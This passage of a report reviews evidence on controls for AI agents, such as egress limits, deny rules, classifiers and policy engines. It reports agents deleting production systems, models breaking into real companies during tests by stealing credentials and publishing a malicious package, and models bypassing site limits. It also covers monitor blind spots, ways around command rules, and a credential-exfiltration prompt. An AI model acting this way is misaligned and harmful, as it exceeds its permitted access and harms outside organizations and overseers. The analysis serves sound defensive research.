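Halamish and Tokarev found that in almost all of the deletions, a coding agent had access to a shell or a code repository and could run destructive commands without confirmation. In one case, a user left a session unattended for about 40 minutes and the agent deleted large parts of a Windows system drive. They also describe an agent at Amazon Web Services that deleted and recreated part of a production environment while troubleshooting, causing an outage of about 13 hours. An earlier version of the article classified that case as a service disruption, so the boundary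 between the categories is unclear.

They conclude that requiring approval for irreversible actions would cover most of the deletions. This is plausible for agents that used ordinary commands, which an ask or deny rule can match. It is less clear for PocketOS, their opening example, where the approval step would have had to recognize a hand-written request. They also claim that their recommended controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases, but publish no case-by-case analysis to support this.

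The catalogue contains little evidence about egress controls. Only 22 cases involved exposed data or secrets, and some of those did not involve an agent's outbound traffic. At Sears Home Services, for instance, customer records linked to an AI chatbot were in a database that anyone could reach from outside, so restricting the chatbot's connections wouldn't have protected them.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) also belongs to a series promoting a product, Cyera's Agent Guardian, for the problem that the catalogue describes. Most of the cases are public, and the commercial interest doesn't make them false, but it is a reason to be careful with choices that Cyera's staff made themselves, such as which records counted as verified. Details also need checking, since the earlier version of the article said that PocketOS had lost some data permanently, which Railway's account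 contradicts.

### Four evaluations with an open route to the internet

The clearest cases of missing egress control are the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three, and the September assessment adds the fourth.

Each task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's prompts wrongly described the models as offline because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions because the purpose was to measure what they could do.

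| Model | What it did | Known harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable, tried eight times to give up, then entered an outside system | Took administrator access, collected credentials and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Took credentials and several hundred rows of production data, and in one run deleted a user's account |
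| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets after its own shut down, then broke into outside systems | Downloaded files and installed a remote-control script before deciding that the company was real and stopping |

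On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began looking for similar cases two days later. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and had found the first three incidents by July 24. The earliest dated from April, about three months before. By the time Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

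The fourth incident, which happened in January, took even longer to find. Anthropic discovered it only in August because the first review had relied on a search by an AI agent that missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation organization. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as serious.

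A working egress control would almost certainly have stopped all four incidents, and Anthropic says so. But these environments were already meant to be isolated, so the incidents are better evidence that companies need to test their egress controls than that such controls work. Other developers had similar trouble in August. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), a model from Meta breached another company's systems during a test, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used an unintended connection to look up answers.

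In the research model's case, the open route ran through machines that the model was allowed to attack, so restricting its own container wouldn't have closed it. Similarly, if a company's agent is allowed to log in to a server, it can use whatever route to the internet that server has, so the egress policy has to cover the server too.

Deny rules for destructive tools would have prevented much less of the harm, because nearly all of it came from intrusion and copying. The one reported account deletion took place through an outside company's own system, which no rule in the harness would have covered. A rule against publishing packages, like the one on CrowdStrike's blocked list, might have stopped Mythos 5 if the rule matched the command.

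### Replaying the incidents against monitors

Anthropic ran the recorded actions from the first three incidents through several of its safeguards, including the auto-mode classifier and an offline monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact.

| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About half of the actions during the attack |
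| Internal research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model had described the harm itself |

The offline monitor did badly on Mythos 5 because it read the model's reasoning, in which the model insisted that the internet was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share of actions flagged rose to about 50%. This result supports the design of auto mode's classifier, which never receives the agent's explanations.

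The percentages are shares of recorded actions, not chances of preventing the harm. In a limited number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried to work around a block and ran into another one, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. The classifier missed most of the research model's actions, possibly because they looked like an ordinary exercise, which its instructions allowed. A network block has an advantage here because it applies whether or not an attack is part of the assignment.

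Egress monitoring without blocking would have given much more warning of Mythos 5's actions than of Opus 4.7's. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package that real machines installed at about its 1,400th. The runs took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so someone alerted at the first connection would probably have had hours to intervene. Opus 4.7 took only about 25 actions to go from discovering the real company to downloading its users' email addresses. At the same pace, that is somewhere between seven and 25 minutes, which is enough time for an automatic shutdown but not for a person who reads alerts once a day.

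### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that watches for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If the classifier flags a tool call, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stricter than auto mode, which lets the agent try another approach.

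Anthropic built this new monitoring after the incidents and with this kind of failure in mind, so it is less impressive that it reliably caught the behavior in the September tests.

Anthropic also asked outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model's own API, and evaluators should confirm the configuration before every evaluation. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access. The false claim that there was no access gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the simulation, while an instruction not to use the internet still applies if the configuration is wrong.

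Milder problems turned up in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- getting around limits in the model's web-fetching tool

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and far less serious than the earlier break-ins.

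These cases are closer to office work than a hacking exercise is. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the detailed examples came from tasks such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. In most of them, the model couldn't finish the task as given and went around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to the forum summary, access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures.

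Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organizations, so it is hard to say which controls would have helped. A proxy that allowed only read requests to unfamiliar sites would probably have blocked the form, but it would also have blocked every legitimate form. It might not have protected the restricted data, because fetching data can look like ordinary reading. A limit inside the web-fetching tool is weaker than a proxy that checks each connection's actual destination. A rule against deletions would not have applied to any of the four kinds of incident.

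### Detection through an unexpected connection

Egress monitoring has exposed at least one real attack, though on build systems rather than agents. In March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a popular add-on for GitHub's build pipelines, so that it exposed the secrets of projects that used it. The security company StepSecurity discovered the compromise when its monitoring detected an outbound connection that the affected builds didn't normally make.

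Build systems suit this method because a build job contacts the same few hosts each time, so a new destination stands out. A coding agent, however, may have good reason to visit a site for the first time. An agent with a narrow job, such as processing invoices, is probably more like a build job. Anthropic's evaluations should have been the easiest case because no outside connections were expected, so a single one would have been enough to raise an alarm.

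### Rates and quiet successes

These accounts don't show how often agents cause damage, because public catalogues don't include the total number of sessions. Cyera counted 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which Halamish and Tokarev attribute to companies letting agents act unattended. But far more people were using coding agents by then, so the number of incidents could have risen even if each session had become safer.

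Anthropic's first review found that six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That rate shouldn't be applied to a company's agents, because the models in the review were told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards. The review also missed the January incident and doesn't establish how many of the runs had a working connection.

The mix of incidents depends on who collects them and why. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception. An agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake might not qualify for that list, but it is a typical case in Cyera's collection. Both collections include only incidents that someone noticed, so they probably overrepresent deletions relative to leaks, which are easier to miss. The best-documented theft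 of files through an approved domain, the Cowork case, was a demonstration by researchers.

Incident reports also don't show how well a control works. Almost all of the deletions in Cyera's data lacked a confirmation step, but this is not strong evidence that confirmation steps prevent deletions. If 95% of all coding agents ran without one, about 95% of the deletions would lack one even if confirmation made no difference. Measuring a control's effect would require comparing agents that have it with similar agents that don't.

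Incident reports rarely cover attempts that controls stopped. If a deny rule had refused the PocketOS agent's request, Crane would have had no reason to write about it and might never have known. Such attempts appear in harness and proxy logs, which companies seldom publish, although Anthropic has described a few that auto mode blocked.

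## What red-team tests found

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The testers know what they tried, and some of the systems they attack already have egress limits or command rules, so their reports give some idea of how well these controls stop a skilled attacker. Incident reports rarely show what would have happened under different controls.

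### NVIDIA's six months of assessments

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 30, 2026, describes six months of work by the company's AI Red Team. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time, and people gave most of them instructions through a chat system. When an agent proved exploitable, the testers usually found the same weaknesses:

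- The agent took instructions from people who should not have had access to it.
- Its tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its outbound traffic.
- Passwords or access tokens were stored in plain text where the agent could read them.

These weaknesses made each other worse. Several agents held one employee's credentials but answered any authorized user of the internal network. The testers could misuse those credentials through the agent, and could often also collect them and use them elsewhere.

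Some agents had narrow, enforced egress limits. These prevented testers who got code running from opening a direct connection to the agent's environment, so they had to do everything through the agent. They had to keep it following instructions, get past filters on its replies, and restart sessions when it began to refuse. NVIDIA reports that this slowed the team down and made its impact less reliable.

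So besides blocking traffic, the egress limit kept the attackers dependent on the model, whose refusals would matter little to attackers with a direct connection. The hypothetical example of 1,000 harmful attempts leaves out this benefit because it treats each control as a separate filter.

Even when the testers couldn't open a direct connection, they could often still persuade the agent to reveal credentials in its chat replies. A network rule can't prevent this without cutting off the chat, which is how the agent receives its work. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports a similar leak in a small experiment, where secrets were included in requests that an intermediary sent to an approved service on the agent's behalf.

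The controls that fit this leak restrict who may talk to the agent and what it can read. Agents that ignored unauthorized users were "significantly harder to test". NVIDIA puts access control first in its rough order of importance, ahead of sandboxing and egress limits, and advises companies to keep long-lived secrets out of the agent's environment.

The most common safeguard in the tests was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behavior, sometimes with a second model checking its inputs or outputs. The testers routinely got past both. NVIDIA still recommends recent frontier models as checkers because they are harder to manipulate, but not as the first line of defense.

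NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested, how many had egress limits, or how much longer those agents took to exploit. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, because it develops OpenShell, an open-source agent sandbox that the post recommends alongside Docker. When NVIDIA announced OpenShell, it claimed that an agent inside it cannot leak credentials or private data even if compromised. The chat result suggests that this claim is too strong, because a sandboxed agent that is allowed to read private data and answer questions can include the data in an answer.

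### Anthropic's phishing exercise

In February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee in an internal exercise. The researcher sent an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic found that Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 repetitions of the prompt.

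Checks based on the user's intent had nothing to detect because the employee had pasted in the instruction. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

Anthropic infers that only limits on the environment work here, but it reports no test run with the upload blocked or the credentials out of reach. The inference is sound as long as the outside address isn't on the egress allowlist. If the attacker had chosen an approved service, as in the Cowork case, a hostname allowlist would not have blocked the upload, and only limiting the files Claude could read would have helped.

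"Only" may be slightly too strong. The exercise came a month before Anthropic introduced auto mode, which later gained a hard deny on data exfiltration. A user's request can't override that rule, so it could in principle have blocked the upload if a classifier had recognized it as exfiltration. Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

The attack succeeded in 24 of 25 runs. If the runs were independent, the true success rate for this prompt was probably between about 80% and 99.9%. But all 25 runs used the same prompt, and one employee fell for one email, so the exercise doesn't indicate how often employees paste in such instructions or how Claude would respond to a cruder version.

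Anthropic staff later shared the successful prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A company that investigates an attack on an agent should keep the evidence where its other agents won't read it.

### Two penetration tests of proprietary agents

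Most published research on agent security concerns open-source software. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) examines whether proprietary products, which go through stricter reviews, are more secure. The IBM Research team tested two such products in 2025 and, in both, ran code of its choice on the machines that hosted the agents.

| | Bug-fixing assistant | Agent-building platform |
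| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes repairs | Lets users design and publish chatbots with tools |
| Least access an attacker needed | Permission to view the code and file a bug report | An ordinary user's access |
| Limits on running code | Lists of permitted and forbidden commands | Very few, because the developers expected users to add safeguards later |
| Outbound traffic | The testers could connect the container to their own server | Unrestricted |
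| What the testers could then reach | Internal resources, including stored copies of repositories that used the assistant | Certificates, internal service addresses and data left over from earlier sessions |

When they tested the assistant, the testers had the source code, a diagram of the infrastructure and a separate copy of the system to attack. They say this access saved time but wasn't necessary, since a determined outsider could have inferred much the same information.

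The assistant's command lists are the closest equivalent in these tests to the deny rules that companies write for destructive tools. Its developers built the allowlist from commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, leaving out dangerous ones such as the standard command for deleting files. They also banned certain options of the permitted commands. The testers still used permitted commands to run arbitrary others, including deletions. One fault was that the assistant skipped its deny list whenever a command matched the allowlist, whereas Claude Code checks deny rules first. Reversing the order would have helped, but pattern matching would still have missed some of the testers' methods.

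Human approval also failed. The assistant started work only when a repository owner tagged a bug report, and its developers told the testers that tagging a report meant consenting to every action the assistant took. But an attacker could put instructions in the report that the assistant would read and the owner wouldn't see.

On the platform, the model identified one piece of code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. Another feature ran users' code without involving the model, so safety training could not have helped there.

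The developers had also relied on their existing cloud security, which included monitoring for unusual behavior. The monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. Monitoring by destination would have had a better chance of detecting it, because an assistant that reads bug reports has no obvious reason to contact an unfamiliar server.

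Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted. It should run with few privileges in an isolated environment that allows outbound connections only to explicitly authorized endpoints. Access to tools should depend on context, such as the user, the task's repository and the sensitivity of the data. They also recommend screening the agent's inputs and outputs, and logging its reasoning, tool calls and effects on the system. They reported their findings to the companies' teams but don't describe a second test, so the paper doesn't show how well the recommended controls would have stopped the attacks.

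To see whether agents had improved since 2025, researchers reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. It had many more safeguards, but users had to set permissions at several levels, with complicated rules about which took precedence. That makes mistakes likely, and an automated audit may miss them because the policy is valid even though it isn't what the user meant. The main session also ran outside the sandbox by default, so a hijacked agent could in theory turn off its own protections.

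### An argument against command rules

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 open-source agents built for offensive security work. Seven had rules to restrict the agent's actions, but all of these rules failed because they checked what the model requested, not what the machine then did. The researchers recommend an egress proxy outside the agent's environment.

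Detailed command rules arguably add little security when the agent's environment is disposable and holds nothing sensitive, because an attacker can then wreck the environment without harming anyone, as long as the network limits hold. If this is right, some agents need only the network limits. The argument doesn't extend to an agent with access to a customer database, because the company can't throw the database away after each task.

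### What "no escapes" can establish

CrowdStrike said in August 2026 that none of its offensive agents had left its intended boundaries. This is the main favorable result from a company that attacks its own containment, but how strong the evidence is depends on the number of runs, which CrowdStrike doesn't give. If 30 independent runs produced no escapes, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level, while with 3,000 such runs the upper limit would be about 0.1%.

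The number of runs isn't enough either, because an agent with an ordinary task may never test the boundary. CrowdStrike says it uses tests designed to find containment failures, which makes the record more meaningful. But it doesn't describe how hard those tests were.

A weak red-team test can make a vulnerable system look safe. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four automated red-teaming services against 10 open-source agent applications in 46 scenarios, each with a specific security policy to violate. A separate program checked whether each violation had happened, so the results didn't depend on the services' own reports. The services succeeded at rates between 21.0% and 25.4%, and together they violated the policy in 18 scenarios. In the other 28, a company that had bought all four services would have received a clean report without knowing whether its agent had resisted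 the attacks or the services had missed a weakness.

Escape counts also leave out any escapes that nobody noticed. Anthropic's first review of its own evaluations missed a break-in that had happened months earlier. CrowdStrike keeps logs that its agents can't alter, which should help detect escapes, but it doesn't say whether anyone searched the logs for them.

CrowdStrike's statement also depends on where the sandbox boundary is. Scientific American reports that agents in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute contacted real people with malicious files. The agents did this without breaking out of the sandbox, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. CrowdStrike's default-deny network makes that outcome less likely. Its statement is best read as evidence that strict containment is workable for offensive agents, though CrowdStrike sells agent security and is one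 of NVIDIA's partners on OpenShell.

### Few targets and no random assignment

Red-team tests have advantages as evidence. The attackers are skilled and adapt when something fails, and NVIDIA and the IBM team attacked agents that companies had built for actual use. The tests are also good for finding problems nobody had thought of. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents. A single concrete example is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, as the paper points out, but it can't establish how common the vulnerability is.

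Published red-team results are subject to selection bias in both directions, because red teams have more to write about when they break in and vendors have more reason to publish when their product withstands the attack. The four weaknesses NVIDIA lists come from agents that proved exploitable. NVIDIA doesn't report how often the agents that resisted had the same weaknesses, so readers can't tell from the list how much each one raises the risk.

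No one assigned the controls at random, either. A team that enforces tight egress limits is probably careful in other ways and may also restrict who can use the agent, which NVIDIA found made testing harder too. Some of the slowdown could therefore have come from other controls. The egress limits probably contributed, since the testers explained that losing the direct connection forced them to work through the agent, but a company can't tell from this how much protection to expect.

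Success rates from different tests are also hard to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. They liken violating the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

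Anthropic's containment post reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a prompt-injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The difference is largely due to the number of tries, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once about 10% of the time. The post also reports a 96% success rate for a phishing prompt, but that prompt came from the user and had already worked. Because the three figures were measured under different conditions, none of them is a general success rate for attacks on Claude.

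The tests provide the least evidence about destructive actions, because these testers mostly wanted to run code and steal data. They also deliberately looked for forms of a command that the rules didn't cover. An agent's accidents are more likely to involve ordinary commands, so the failure of the assistant's command lists in these tests is a poor guide to how many accidents such lists prevent.

It is better to test defenses against the same set of attacks, changing only the defense. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested 74 attacks on coding agents this way. All 74 succeeded with no defense, an allowlist stopped 8, and a command sandbox stopped 18.

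## What experiments on blocking tool calls measured

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which auto mode's classifier and a person reading a permission prompt judged the same dangerous commands. Neither check is an egress control or an ordinary deny rule, but the published counts show how often both missed the same command, which tests of agent safeguards rarely report.

### People and a classifier judge the same commands

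A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

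Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. By subtraction, testers and auto mode both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
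| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers approved 110 of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier missed. They approved 86.4% of all the commands, so they would have approved about 100 of those 116 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. They refused only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. If every command were different, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used, and if there were only a few, the evidence for a correlation is weaker.

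The covariance in Littlewood and Strigini's formula is about +0.9 percentage points here, whereas it was negative in the invented example. A likely reason is that the testers and the classifier both judged the text of a command, so both could miss a harmful command that looked harmless.

The correlation between the testers' mistakes and the classifier's explains only part of why human review added so little. Putting the testers behind the classifier would have cut the number of missed commands from 116 to 110. If their mistakes had been independent, the number would still have been about 100. The larger reason is that the testers caught so few commands. Putting the classifier behind the testers would have cut the number missed from 910 to 110.

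The code wasn't the testers' own and no real system was at risk, so a developer guarding a production database might read commands more carefully. Fatigue also lowered the testers' refusal rate, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. That fits with daily use, in which people approve nearly every prompt.

The 89% is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result.

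The same announcement compares real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode. People who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work, and the safety systems may flag sessions differently in the two modes.

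### Consent is harder to judge than danger

Anthropic had published error rates for the classifier when it introduced auto mode in March. The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

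| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks a call only when both stages of the classifier agree, so the second stage makes the classifier miss more calls it should block. Adding a layered control has the opposite effect, because any one control can block a call. Anthropic accepted the extra misses to remove most of the false alarms, which would have interrupted about one call in twelve without the second stage.

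The 17% is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified that the command would delete something or overwrite a shared history, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. It found something that looked like approval and didn't check whether that approval covered the full effect of the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't asked for a force-push, and approval of an earlier force-push doesn't extend to later ones.

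Anthropic varied the information the classifier received. When it received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. The user's messages are therefore necessary, but they are also the main source of error. Anthropic also tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

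This error can't occur with an ordinary deny rule, because the rule doesn't depend on what the user said. That is another reason to use one for actions that must never run.

### Outside tests and three blocked actions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, Apollo shared a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

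Across both sets, including the attacks Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the unseen set had also started at 12%, the two changes would bring it to just under 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

Anthropic also commissioned the evaluation company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The scenarios ended in irreversible harm such as fraud or leaked data.

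| Model and harness | Successful attacks without automatic review | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.0% | 5.8% |

The absence of successful attacks with auto mode on is weak evidence of its effect, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. Without auto mode, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded across three models, or about two in 2,160 attempts, so the drop to zero could easily be luck. OpenAI's results better show what a review step can add, since Codex's Auto-review mode stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

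The comparison between the two companies needs more caution. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser tools, so the test did not include the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attacks were originally tuned against an older Claude model, which if anything should have favored OpenAI.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one case, Claude tried to grant full administrative control for the billing request. In another, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the third, Claude tried to stop processes in about 2,000 containers during a long session and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.

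In these cases, a single check stopped both disclosure and destruction. An egress allowlist that left out the code-sharing site could also have stopped the report. It probably wouldn't have prevented the deletions, because an agent that manages training jobs needs a connection to the cluster. Anthropic doesn't say how many similar actions auto mode let through.

### Three policy engines

NOMOS and three other research systems from 2026 use a policy engine to check each proposed tool call against formal rules. They differ in who writes the rules and when.

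*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system in which people set the rules before the agent starts, in a logic language called Datalog. A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but a person has to check the translation. FORGE records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action, so a rule can block an email to an outside address if the agent has read both untrusted text and sensitive data. The rule would allow the same email if the agent had read only a public document.

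In a small test, a document contained instructions to send top-secret files to an outsider. An agent with only a written warning against leaks sent the files in all five runs, while with FORGE it sent them in none and still completed every ordinary summary.

The larger test used AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, each repeated five times. Palumbo and colleagues tried two policies in the same engine. The stricter one forbids consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted text. The other checks whether the user asked for the effect and whether the target came from an acceptable source. Without either policy, the agent completed 79% of ordinary tasks, and 25.2% of attacks succeeded. The attack success rate was nearly the same under both policies, at 1.5% with the stricter one and 1.7% with the other, but the agent completed only 32% of ordinary tasks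 under the stricter policy, compared with 57% under the other.

On τ²-bench, where breaking the business policy often makes a task fail, rules that block tool calls raised the completion rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Checking an action against the rules typically took less than a millisecond, but blocking one added time because the agent had to try again.

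In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and records of attacks. A program called a solver then searches for cases in which each draft would break a stated security requirement. A person reviews the result, and the rules then stay fixed.

Two of these rules closely match the controls that companies combine. One denies any call marked as a deletion unless the user's task requires deletion. The other denies any call that sends data or money outward unless the task requires sending. If a user asks for a summary of an inbox, the agent can't delete or forward messages, even if a message contains instructions to do so. If the user asks it to delete old drafts, the deletion rule no longer blocks the call, but further rules check where the target came from. Those rules also reject an address planted by an attacker, even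 when the task involves sending email.

ActGov falls between an ordinary deny rule, which ignores the user's request, and auto mode, which interprets the request again for each action. A prompt injection can't create permission to delete, because permission comes only from the user's words. An overeager agent is harder to stop this way. "Clean up old branches" does call for deletion, so the rule would let the agent try to delete branches, and the harness would need another rule to decide whether that includes the shared branches. All the attacks in the evaluation were prompt injections, so it doesn't show how well the rules handle overeager agents.

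Zhang and colleagues developed the rules on half of the attacks and tested them on the other half. On AgentDojo, with four models, the attack success rate fell from between 3.1% and 6.9% to zero, and task completion fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from outside sources, the attack success rate fell from between 3.6% and 11.1% to at most 0.7%. Task completion fell by up to 17 points, but didn't fall with one model.

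The agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks under rules made for a different benchmark. When the researchers applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under rules made for AgentDyn. When they applied the AgentDyn rules to AgentDojo, completion fell from 76% to 22%. A company using such rules would probably need to redo them whenever its agents take on a new kind of work.

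*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google, uses a language model to write a new policy for every task. The model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but nothing an attacker could have planted. The policy lists the permitted sequences of tool calls. For "pay my Acme invoice", the agent would have to read the invoices first, and could then pay only Acme and only the amount it had found.

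If the user's request leaves part of the task to an outside source ("do the tasks on my to-do list"), Sapien leaves part of the policy blank, and the model fills it in after the agent fetches the list. An attacker who can edit the list can therefore influence the policy, but could also simply add a malicious task.

Tiffany and colleagues tested security in the worst case, where an attacker fully controls the agent, by checking whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model, while a simple list of allowed tools ruled out 83% to 87%.

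The gap was wider on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks in realistic office and coding software. Sapien ruled out 65% of attacks there, while the tool list ruled out 32% because the attacks used tools that the task needed. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the content the agent wrote, such as a false statement in a report, which can't be checked with fixed rules.

| Engine | Who writes the rules | Successful attacks on AgentDojo, without and with | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with |
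| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FORGE, less strict policy | People, in advance | 25.2%, 1.7% | 79%, 57% |
| ActGov, four models | A model drafts, a solver checks, a person reviews | 3.1–6.9%, 0% | 65–88%, 61–76% |
| Sapien, four models | A model, for each task | 100% by assumption, 5–7% | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 |

The rows can't be used to rank the engines because the tests differed. Sapien's 5–7% is the share of attacks that its policies would permit if the agent followed all of the attacker's instructions. The other two figures also depend on how often the model followed such instructions. FORGE ran with an older model, GPT-4o, which followed them more often.

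Sapien interferes least with useful work but takes the most time. Writing the policy lengthened the average Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds, and it accounted for about two thirds of the running time on the short AgentDojo tasks. FORGE adds little overhead when it runs, but people have to write and maintain its rules. Yu and colleagues found that a simpler method, AgentDojo's own tool filter, reduced task completion by more than twice as much as NOMOS did and still let 11.8% of attacks succeed.

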